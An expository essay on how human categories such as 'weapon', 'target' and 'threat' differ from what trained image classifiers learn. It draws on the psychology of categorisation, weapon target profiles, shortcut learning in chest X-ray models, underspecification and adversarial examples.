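# Machine classifiers, human categories and the definition of targets

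## Human categories, classifiers and target profiles

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a list of classes, such as "armoured vehicle" or "lorry". Engineers usually make one by using a learning program to adjust it until its output matches the labels people have given to a collection of pictures. Arms makers put classifiers into weapons that select targets by sensor, and some schools run them on cameras to look for guns. In both cases somebody has a category in mind, and the machine applies a rule about patterns in sensor data. The category and the rule each have an extension, which is the set of things it covers, and the two extensions can differ a good deal without any test showing it.

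Suppose an engineer collects 100 photographs, 50 of enemy armoured vehicles and 50 of civilian lorries. Every armoured vehicle in the collection has both tracks and a turret, and no lorry has either. A rule that flags anything with tracks classifies all 100 correctly, and so does a rule that flags anything with a turret. But the two rules would disagree about a bulldozer, which only the tracks rule would flag. They would also disagree about a wheeled armoured car with a turret, because it has no tracks. Both rules would flag a burnt-out enemy tank, although nobody has a reason to attack it again.

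If *S* is the set of tested examples and *A* and *B* are the extensions of the two rules, a perfect score for both shows that *A* ∩ *S* = *B* ∩ *S*, but gives no information about things outside *S*. A larger and more varied *S* leaves less room for the rules to differ, but they may still differ as long as *S* is only a sample. Judging which rule is better also requires knowing what the human category covers, which is harder than it seems.

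### How people sort things

Much of philosophy and psychology used to define a category by a list of conditions. Anything that met them all was a member, and all members were equally good examples. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that many ordinary words instead cover objects linked by overlapping similarities, like relatives who look alike but have no single trait in common. For example, if four items have the features AB, BC, CD and DE, each shares a feature with at least one other, but no feature is common to all four. Rosch and Mervis (1975) tested this idea in *Family Resemblances*.

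Rosch and Mervis took six everyday categories with twenty members each and gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Each attribute scored one point for every member of the category that had it, and an item's "family resemblance" was the sum of its attributes' scores. These sums correlated strongly with other people's earlier ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute that applied to all twenty members, and the other two had none.

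Of the six categories, "weapon" had the highest correlation. Its five most typical members (gun, knife, sword, bomb and hand grenade) had nine attributes in common. The five least typical (poison, scissors, words, foot and screwdriver) had none in common. In a further experiment, students wrote down which categories each item belonged to, and the poorer examples of weapons tended to belong more clearly to another category.

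Rosch and Mervis report that students and audiences resisted this finding, insisting that all members of a category must share many attributes even when they could not name one without a counterexample. They attribute this to the category name, which brings to mind the best examples, and those do share many attributes. Anyone who has to describe a weapon in advance, or pick pictures of weapons for a training set, could make the same mistake. The description will fit guns and swords well but may not fit a less typical weapon, such as a screwdriver.

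The same paper connects typicality with cue validity, the frequency of a feature within a category divided by its total frequency across all the relevant categories. If ten objects in a room have a trigger and eight of them are guns, the cue validity of a trigger for "gun" is 0.8. Adding thirty power drills to the room lowers it to 0.2 without any change to the guns.

People can be unsure whether a less typical item belongs to a category at all. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had thirty students judge 540 item-category pairs in two separate sessions, deciding each time whether the item belonged to the category. The students agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed with each other about bookends and often reversed their own earlier answers. So for some items there may be no settled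 human answer for a classifier to match.

How a mind stores such a category is a separate matter, and psychologists have argued about it for decades. On the prototype view, people keep something like an average member and compare new things with it. On the exemplar view, they keep many individual examples and compare new things with all of them. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986 is the best-known mathematical version of the exemplar view. It places every object in a space whose dimensions are features such as size or shape. In its common form, the distance between a new object *i* and a stored example *j* is

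$$d_{ij} = \left(\sum_m w_m\,|x_{im}-x_{jm}|^r\right)^{1/r}$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of object *i* on dimension *m*, $w_m$ is the attention that the person pays to that dimension, and *r* sets the way in which differences on several dimensions combine. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance:

$$s_{ij} = e^{-c\,d_{ij}}$$

with *c* controlling how steep the fall is. The probability that the person puts *i* in category *A* is the summed similarity of *i* to the stored members of *A*, divided by its summed similarity to everything stored.

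Suppose *c* = 1 and a new object lies at distances 1 and 3 from two remembered weapons and at distance 2 from each of two remembered tools, so its average distance from each pair is 2. Its similarities to the weapons are 0.37 and 0.05, for a total of 0.42, and its similarity to each tool is 0.135, for a total of 0.27. The model gives "weapon" a probability of about 0.61 because the one close match adds more similarity than the two moderate ones combined. The attention weights matter just as much, since two people who remember the same examples can classify a new object differently if one attends to sharpness and the other to size.

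Mueller (2020) treats the dispute as still open in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, which compares human categorisation with image classifiers. He notes that stored examples handle categories whose members differ a lot, such as chairs, better than an average does, since the average may not describe any actual chair.

Both views leave open which features count, as Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985. A plum and a lawnmower share countless attributes, such as weighing less than 10,000 kilograms and taking up space, yet nobody thinks them alike. Similarity can explain a category only once something has determined which attributes matter, and Murphy and Medin held that people determine this using their knowledge of causes and functions. Their best-known example is a guest who jumps into a swimming pool with his clothes on. Onlookers conclude that he is drunk because they know how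 drink affects judgement and drunkenness would explain what they saw, even though nobody would list wet clothes as a feature of drunkenness. Biologists rely on similar knowledge when they class the dolphin as a mammal despite its shape.

### Categories that a goal or a role fixes

The categories that Rosch and Mervis studied partly reflect which features occur together in the world. Things with feathers also tend to have wings and build nests, so the members of "bird" resemble each other. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that group things by purpose instead of resemblance. One of his examples is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which includes children, the dog, the stereo and a blanket. These do not look alike, and each closely resembles many things outside the category.

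In one of Barsalou's experiments, 24 students saw sets of four items and tried to name a category that covered all four. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Half the students first read a short story, which for this set was about a man in Las Vegas whom the Mafia wanted dead. Students who read a story mostly gave the same answer, with agreement of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means that everybody named the same category. Without a story, agreement fell to 0.59, or nearly six different categories for every twelve labels. A story gave no such help with ordinary categories such as fruit, where agreement was 0.98 without one. The students without a story faced the same difficulty as the engineer with the 100 photographs, because several rules fitted the examples and they could not tell from the examples which one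 was meant.

Categories made to serve a goal still have better and worse members. Twelve students who ranked items as members of such categories agreed strongly on the order (0.87 on average) but disagreed about whether some items belonged at all. The order also has a different basis in these categories. The best examples of "things not to eat on a diet" are those with the most calories, and Barsalou reports from earlier work that resemblance to the other members bore no relation to typicality in categories of this kind. He warns against generalising from the few categories he tried, which included "things that can attack something".

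Other categories depend on the role a thing plays in a relation. Arthur Markman and Hunt Stilwell argued in 2001 that many everyday nouns name such roles, and they called these categories "role-governed". *Licensing Novel Role-Governed Categories* gives the example of *guest* and *host*, the two parties to a visit. A person's face or clothes do not show which of the two they are. According to *Judgments of learning impair rule-based discovery*, a "hunter" can be a lion, a human or a start-up company, as long as it pursues something. Gentner and Kurtz (2004), in *Relational Categories*, draw much the same contrast between relational categories and "entity" categories, whose members share many intrinsic features.

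There is less experimental support for this than for typicality. Kittur, Hummel and Holyoak (2004), in *Feature- vs. Relation-Defined Categories*, observed that research on category learning had dealt almost exclusively with features. Goldwater, Markman and Stilwell (2011), in *The empirical case for role-governed categories*, still described the existing evidence as scant and added three experiments. There is little doubt that role categories exist, since anyone can list a dozen of them, but it is less certain how people learn and store them.

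None of these psychologists tested the words "target" and "threat", but both fairly clearly name relations. A target is something that somebody has reason to strike, and a threat is something that may harm somebody. An object can therefore become or stop being either one while looking the same. A kitchen knife lying on a chopping board becomes a threat when a man runs at a cashier with it, and stops being one when he drops it and leaves. A school bus becomes a candidate for attack if an army starts to move ammunition in it, because an object's use is among the grounds for attacking it under the law of war. It stops being a candidate when the school gets it back.

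Many targets look alike, and appearance is an excellent cue to a target's role when function tightly constrains form. A battle tank has armour, tracks and a large gun because its job demands them, and people seldom build such a thing for any other purpose, so a rule about appearance can do well. But the link between appearance and role is a correlation, and correlations hold in some places and periods and fail in others. "Tank" may come close to being a category of appearance, but what a commander means by a target is closer to "enemy tank whose crew is still fighting", which is not a category of appearance.

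### What a classifier takes in and gives out

To a classifier a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them, which record the strength of red, green and blue at each point. The program puts these numbers through a long series of fixed calculations, whose settings come from training, and ends up with one raw score per class. A standard last step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into positive shares that add up to 1:

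$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With raw scores of 2 for "armoured vehicle", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus", the shares come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The shares compare the listed classes with each other, and they add up to 1 whatever the camera was pointing at. Mueller gives the example of VGG-16, a widely used classifier of the last decade, whose list of 1,000 classes included more than 100 kinds of dog but no class "dog". When shown an unfamiliar kind of dog, it returned the name of a particular breed. Mueller remarks that an answer as specific as "Chesapeake Bay Retriever" suggests more precision than the system has. Newer systems that accept a class name typed in ordinary words are less tied to a fixed list, but they must still connect those words to a pattern in the pixels.

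Mueller also doubts that the program itself explains much of the similarity between a classifier's classes and human categories. He thinks the similarity may well come from the training sets people design, and that the same program could just as easily learn categories no human would recognise. The classifiers he examined could not handle categories made to serve a goal, because people make those up on the spot by searching through what they already know.

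A share of 0.67 is not yet a decision. Somebody has to choose a threshold, and the system flags whatever scores above it. Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a non-target that the system flags, and a false negative is a target that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are targets, and recall is the share of targets that the system flags:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{targets flagged}}{\text{everything flagged}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{targets flagged}}{\text{all targets}}$$

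The table works both through for an invented system that looks for armoured vehicles in traffic.

| Traffic and threshold | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Others flagged | Others not flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 targets, 950 others; threshold 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 19 | 931 | 45/64 = 70% | 45/50 = 90% |
| 50 targets, 950 others; threshold 0.8 | 35 | 15 | 5 | 945 | 35/40 = 88% | 35/50 = 70% |
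| 50 targets, 9,950 others; threshold 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 199 | 9,751 | 45/244 = 18% | 45/50 = 90% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the false alarms from 19 to 5 but triples the number of missed targets. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each type of error does, and the classifier cannot calculate that. Accuracy, the share of all items that the system sorts correctly, is a poor guide here because a system that never flagged anything would score 95%, close to the 97.6% in the first row.

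The last row has the same classifier, threshold and number of targets as the first, and the system still wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. Precision falls from 70% to 18% because there are more of those vehicles. The power drills example showed the same effect, since precision is the cue validity of the whole rule. A precision figure therefore describes a system in a particular place, and a maker who quotes one without describing the traffic there has given incomplete information.

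Calculating any of these figures also means treating the labels as correct and counting only the items that somebody collected and labelled. For the 100 photographs, the tracks rule and the turret rule would each produce a table showing no errors.

### Target profiles and intended targets

This problem arose with weapons long before anyone trained a classifier. Richard Moyes set it out in an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. He divides weapons by what the user specifies. The user of a rifle or an artillery shell picks a place and a time, and the weapon applies force there and then, whatever is at that spot. The user of a landmine, or of certain guided missiles, specifies a kind of thing. The weapon then waits or searches, and applies force when and where its sensors register a match. Moyes calls the conditions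 for a match the *target profile* and the things the user means to hit the *intended target set*.

His main example is the mine. A common anti-personnel mine contains a spring and explodes when more than 10 kilograms presses on it. International law describes such a weapon as one designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person, but the spring responds only to weight. The mine's target profile is "more than 10 kg", which includes soldiers, farmers, most children old enough to walk, goats, cattle and any vehicle that drives over it. An anti-vehicle mine may need more than 150 kilograms. Its user wants to stop military vehicles, but the profile also includes tractors, buses and ambulances. These weights are illustrative, and actual mines vary.

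Anything that exceeds the anti-vehicle mine's threshold of 150 kilograms also exceeds the anti-personnel mine's threshold of 10, so the anti-vehicle mine has the narrower target profile. That profile still covers much more than the people who lay the mine intend to hit. It may also miss some intended targets, since a courier on a light motorcycle could ride over the mine without setting it off.

The vocabulary of the table carries over directly. Let *P* be the set of things that match the profile, *T* the intended target set, and *E* the things that actually come within reach of the weapon. Then

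$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap T \cap E|}{|P \cap E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap T \cap E|}{|T \cap E|}$$

The designer fixes *P*, but the user can often do more about *E*. On a road that only an army uses, nearly everything heavy enough to set off the mine may be a military vehicle. If the army withdraws and the farmers come back, the share of military vehicles can drop to zero even though the mine's spring has not changed. Article 36 makes the same point about weapons that home in on the heat of vehicle engines. If such a weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. In *Target profiles and labels*, an Article 36 podcast, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) mention missile-defence systems that have hit civilian aircraft because the aircraft also fit the profile. Minor adds that this was unusual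 because armies normally keep tight control over where and for how long such systems operate.

Testing a weapon only on its intended targets measures recall but not precision, because the test includes nothing for the weapon to flag by mistake. In the engine-heat example, the maker could easily overlook this. Suppose the maker tries the weapon on several types of armoured vehicle, finds that it detects them all, and tells the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. Article 36 objects that nobody has checked what else triggers the weapon.

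A narrower target profile can sometimes reduce the number of wrong objects a system hits. Article 36 mentions systems tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. But a narrower profile also misses more real targets, because their sensor data may not match it exactly. The first two rows of the table show the same trade-off, though there it depends on a threshold rather than on physical parts such as steel springs and microphones.

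Narrowing a target profile helps much less when the category depends on a role. A profile that picks out one warship will still match it after the crew has surrendered, because the engines sound the same. Article 36 comes to a similar conclusion about people. Whether somebody is a combatant can change, so it is hard to see which marks a sensor could use to track it reliably. A wounded soldier whom the law protects may give off much the same signals as one who is still fighting. Moyes writes that a target profile is "always only an approximation of intent", and he expects the gap between the two to matter more as a weapon encounters more objects, and more varied ones, over time. That seems right for roles, and better sensors would not close the gap unless they could detect what changes when the role does.

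One advantage of the mine over more elaborate weapons is that anybody can state its profile in a few words and work out, without testing it, that a cow will match. A profile produced by machine learning may not allow this. Article 36 notes that people may be unable to find out which characteristics of an object trigger such a system, and that the objects it flags by mistake need not resemble the intended target in any way a human would notice. The commander then has to judge what lies inside *P* from the tests that somebody thought to run.

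## What a classifier learns from labelled examples

The target profile of a trained classifier results from a long series of small adjustments, not from anyone writing it down. Each adjustment brings the program's output slightly closer to a label. The program's settings start at random values, or at values from training on another task, and the program then repeats three steps.

In the first step, the classifier makes a prediction. The invented classifier described earlier, for example, gave "armoured vehicle" a share of 0.67 and "lorry" a share of 0.24. In the second step, the program compares these shares with the label and calculates a *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the labelled class's share. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the label is "armoured vehicle" and 1.41 if it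 is "lorry".

In the third step, the program adjusts the settings. It works out whether slightly increasing each setting would raise or lower the loss, then moves that setting a little in the direction that lowers it. Suppose the label was "lorry" and the adjustment changes the raw scores for "armoured vehicle", "lorry" and "bus" from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.3, 1.8 and −0.1. The share for "lorry" rises from 0.24 to 0.57, and the loss falls from 1.41 to 0.56. Real adjustments are usually much smaller, and the program makes them for a few pictures at a time, going through the whole collection repeatedly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a chest X-ray classifier with 6,963,081 adjustable settings in this way.

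Over a whole training set, the program tries to make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of pictures, $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its label, $\theta$ stands for all the settings, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the prediction and $\ell$ is the loss on one picture. The formula has no term for the definition that the labellers had in mind. Suppose one labeller looks for armoured vehicles and another looks for armoured vehicles whose crews are still fighting. If every armoured vehicle in the collection has a fighting crew, the two labellers write identical labels. Both sets of labels then give the same $L(\theta)$ for every $\theta$, so training cannot favour one definition over the other. A definition can affect the classifier only by changing a label or which pictures somebody collects.

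### Many rules with the same score

Engineers normally hold back a random part of the collection and test the finished classifier on it. This test catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training pictures. But the held-back pictures come from the same places, cameras and seasons as the rest, so any accidental pattern in the training set is probably in the test set too.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many different classifiers that score about equally well on held-back data. Training on the 100 photographs, for instance, could return either the tracks rule or the turret rule. A process that selects only by score will return one of these classifiers more or less arbitrarily, even if another is closer to what the engineer wanted.

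To test this, they trained the same image classifier 50 times on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's score on the ordinary pictures did not predict its score on the pixelated ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 25% of ordinary pictures from 113 classes of object, and on 51% of pictures showing the same classes in unusual positions and settings.

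Ten copies of a classifier for eye disease similarly differed more in their scores on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The networks in this 2020 work are old, but the argument does not depend on their age. Two copies of a target recogniser could pass the same acceptance test and still have different target profiles, and chance would determine which one the buyer received.

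### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not belong to the intended category. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gathers many scattered examples under this name. In the simplest, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but performs at chance when the shapes can appear anywhere.

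At least three rules fit the star and moon pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The program's design affects which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the position rule, because it applies the same calculation at every position in a picture.

Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues recount an experiment in which rats appeared to find their way through a maze by subtle differences of colour, which was odd because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. (The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, which the researcher confirmed by email in 2019.)

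A target recogniser that relies on a shortcut can do well on its labelled examples and fail elsewhere. In an invented example, an engineer has 500 pictures with tanks, of which 475 show snow, and 500 pictures without tanks, of which 475 show no snow. A rule that answers "tank" whenever it detects snow classifies 475 + 475 = 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, or 95%. Its precision and recall are also 95%. If the system is then used in a region without snow, where half the scenes contain a tank, the rule never answers "tank", so its accuracy is 50% and its recall is zero.

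The collection's 25 tanks without snow and 25 snowy scenes without tanks provide some evidence against the snow rule. A rule that recognised every tank would score 100%, so training to reduce the loss favours it, but fairly weakly. A program that always gives "tank" a share of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69. If it uses only the snow and gives the likelier answer a share of 0.95, its loss drops to 0.20. Snow alone therefore removes 71% of the loss, and learning about tanks can remove at most the other 29%.

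Suppose the program also learns to detect the shape of a tank but gets this right only 80% of the time, because many tanks are small or half hidden, and suppose these mistakes have nothing to do with snow. When it detects a tank's shape in a scene without snow, the odds that the label is "tank" are

$$\frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.05}{0.95} = \frac{4}{19}$$

which is a probability of about 17%. The best guess at the label is therefore "no tank". In the snowless region a program that combined the two clues perfectly would still find no tanks at a threshold of 0.5, even though its shape detector works four times out of five.

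D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure, which they call structural, from underspecification. A structural failure occurs when the shortcut improves the score on the training distribution, so the best-scoring classifier has to use it. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Underspecification occurs when a rule without the shortcut would score just as well. If all 500 tank pictures had shown snow and none of the others had, a snow rule and a perfect tank rule would both have scored 100%. In either case, adding pictures of tanks in summer would have helped, but adding more snowy tank pictures would not.

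In a popular but unverified story, an army commissioned a tank detector and found that it had learned to recognise the weather in the photographs instead. Geirhos and colleagues call this the "tank legend". Much better evidence of this kind of error comes from hospitals.

### X-ray classifiers that recognised the hospital

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Anything that revealed where an X-ray came from would therefore help predict its label.

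A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right about 99.95% of the NIH's test X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was the small metal token, different at each hospital, that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning or image processing could have left traces throughout the image.

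The researchers scored their pneumonia classifiers by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A classifier trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Much of the 0.931 therefore came from telling the two hospitals apart. A rule that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861, because more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai.

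These comparisons could reflect other differences between the hospitals, so Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment. They put together five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new X-rays from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
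|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the classifier did on X-rays from the familiar hospitals, but this advantage never carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there had the label "pneumonia", but the rise in the middle column is large and hard to explain except by the shortcut. An engineer who looked only at that column would have chosen the worst classifier for use elsewhere.

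Training on a single hospital does not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the two departments had different pneumonia rates. The researchers learned only later, by looking through the images, that the departments used scanners from different makers and that one department stored its images with the colours inverted.

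The COVID-19 pandemic produced an even more extreme case. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of classifier that several groups had reported as highly accurate. The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients in its dataset came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the X-rays without COVID-19 all came from the NIH. Every difference between the two sources, medical or not, therefore matched the label perfectly. The classifier lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

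DeGrave and colleagues considered whether the classifier had learned a real sign of disease and did worse at the new hospitals only because the label meant something different there. Some patients at those hospitals had tested positive without any visible change in their lungs. But performance still dropped when the researchers counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then swapped the markers that label left and right between X-rays. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, even though the lungs were unchanged, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size.

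A second classifier, trained on X-rays from a single region of Spain, also did badly elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even a good score at a new hospital may not rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital, and this helps its score wherever the disease is more common in one sex. Similarly, a target recogniser that did well in a second country could still be relying on churned-up ground if tanks in both countries usually stood on it.

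### Later findings on shortcuts

Researchers have since learned more about when classifiers learn shortcuts, though *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. The existing definitions all describe a shortcut as something that is easy to learn but does not solve the underlying task. A feature is easy to learn only relative to others, so whether it is a shortcut depends on which other features the data contain.

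*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a network learned a shortcut more easily when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the true label. The paper also tested a network on Waterbirds, a standard collection of pictures in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The network learned one possible shortcut faster than the true label and another more slowly. The larger number of land birds also became a shortcut, and early in training the network gave the same answer for every picture. A collection with few pictures of tanks could have a similar effect.

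*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves mathematically that the standard training method prioritizes a shortcut in one artificial task, where the correct answer depends on a combination of two features. Real pictures are much messier. The paper also calls some assumptions behind existing remedies "tenuous", including that networks learn shortcuts faster than the intended features. The Waterbirds experiment supports that caution, because the network there learned the shortcut more slowly.

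*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data and found that the damage was spread over the whole network. This suggests that it would be difficult to find and remove a single part that holds the shortcut. The early layers contributed mostly by picking up the shortcut, and the later layers mostly by losing the intended features. The pattern varied enough between datasets and types of network that the paper recommends choosing a remedy for each combination separately.

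Better data can help reduce shortcut learning. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked collections of COVID-19 X-rays for two shortcuts, sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. This kind of check can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for. Adding more data of the same kind may do little. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* still names shortcut learning as a major reason for the shortage of clinically usable X-ray models.

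### Children and networks with the same examples

People also learn categories from examples that fit many rules, but they usually need far fewer examples than classifiers do. Their preferences exclude most of the possible rules. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) compared these preferences in children and a neural network by testing both on the same invented objects.

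The 24 children were between five and seven years old and took part by video call. Each learned six categories with made-up names such as "modi" and "zorg". Size, shape or surface pattern defined each category. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects for six seconds per pair, and the experimenter named the category for one, three or all six pairs. For any remaining pairs, the experimenter only said "Look at these!" The child then picked out the members from twelve new objects, six of which belonged.

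The pairs also came in two forms. In "high-alignment" pairs, two objects from different categories differed only in the feature that mattered, which made it easy to notice. In "low-alignment" pairs, they differed in other ways too. The network was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, trained 20 times from different random seeds. The table gives the average proportion correct with one labelled pair and with six.

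| Defining feature | Alignment | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Shape | High | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | High | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Size | Low | 0.56 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shape | Low | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pattern | Low | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.93 |

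Shape was easy for the children and hard for the network, and the reverse was true of size. With a single labelled high-alignment pair, the children identified every member of the shape categories, while the network performed close to chance. Low alignment reduced the children's accuracy by about 20 percentage points overall. Additional labels made no reliable difference to the children's accuracy. The extra labels helped the network with pattern, but with shape only when alignment was high.

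The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. The children's score counted how many of the six members they identified, which resembles recall, whereas the network's score counted every picture. The network also received a signal indicating whether an unlabelled pair belonged together, which the children did not, and it went through its examples 200 times. These differences make it unwise to ask which learner did better, but they do not easily explain why the order of difficulty was reversed. Earlier experiments on texture and shape in image classifiers are consistent with that reversal. A person who labels pictures with shape in mind should not assume that shape is the feature a network will learn most readily.

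### Errors, unseen patterns or artefacts

People can see snow and metal tokens, but classifiers also respond to things people can't see, as *adversarial examples* show. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, in ways that make a classifier give a different answer. In the best-known case, a classifier identified a slightly altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers disagree about how to interpret such failures.

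Many of them first took adversarial examples for plain errors, caused by random quirks of the training set or by the way the program behaves far from any picture it has seen. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many come from real patterns that people do not use. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two classes, which they label *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted small change δ:

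$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A faint texture that is positive for most tanks and negative for most other things is a useful feature, but it is not robust if an invisible change can reverse its sign. Training to minimise the average loss favours any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such fragile features carry real information. They altered each training picture very slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures from ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. A classifier trained on the original pictures scored 95.3%.

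In a stricter version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so that all the cats might be labelled "dogs". A classifier that learned from these labels by relying on what people see would call real cats dogs. The new classifier still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, so the invisible patterns must have carried information about the classes.

This does not account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not use such patterns, and a classifier trained on those learns nothing that works on ordinary pictures. So at least some adversarial examples are errors in the older sense. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, so the features interfere with one another. The experiment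 with the relabelled pictures shows that useful invisible patterns exist, but it does not rule out other causes.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) argues that dividing patterns into random noise and real features leaves out artefacts. A lens flare in a photograph reliably shows where the light source is, but its appearance depends partly on the lens and it is not an object in the scene. A pattern that helps a classifier could likewise be a product of how the program processes pictures. It could also be a real property that people cannot perceive, just as some birds see colours in each other's plumage that look uniformly dull to humans.

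Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date supports "emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "emeralds are green". People expect later emeralds to be green because of the categories they already use, and W. V. Quine suggested that evolution had shaped which similarities they notice. A network has a different history, so it may generalise differently from the same examples and sometimes be right.

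One test Buckner proposes for identifying artefacts is to intervene on a feature and see what else changes. Removing the metal token from an X-ray does not change whether the patient has pneumonia, and melting the snow does not remove the tank. But he considers this test too strict for some sciences, and argues that whether something is an artefact depends partly on the purpose. A trace left by one model of camera is useless for recognising tanks, but it may help an investigator establish where a photograph came from.

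People may be able to interpret some of these inputs. In 2019 Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed volunteers images that look like nonsense but that classifiers label with confidence, and asked which label a computer would choose. Buckner reports that the volunteers did better than chance on most of the images. Zhou and Firestone suggested that classifiers may respond to the same resemblances that people see, but cannot distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is.

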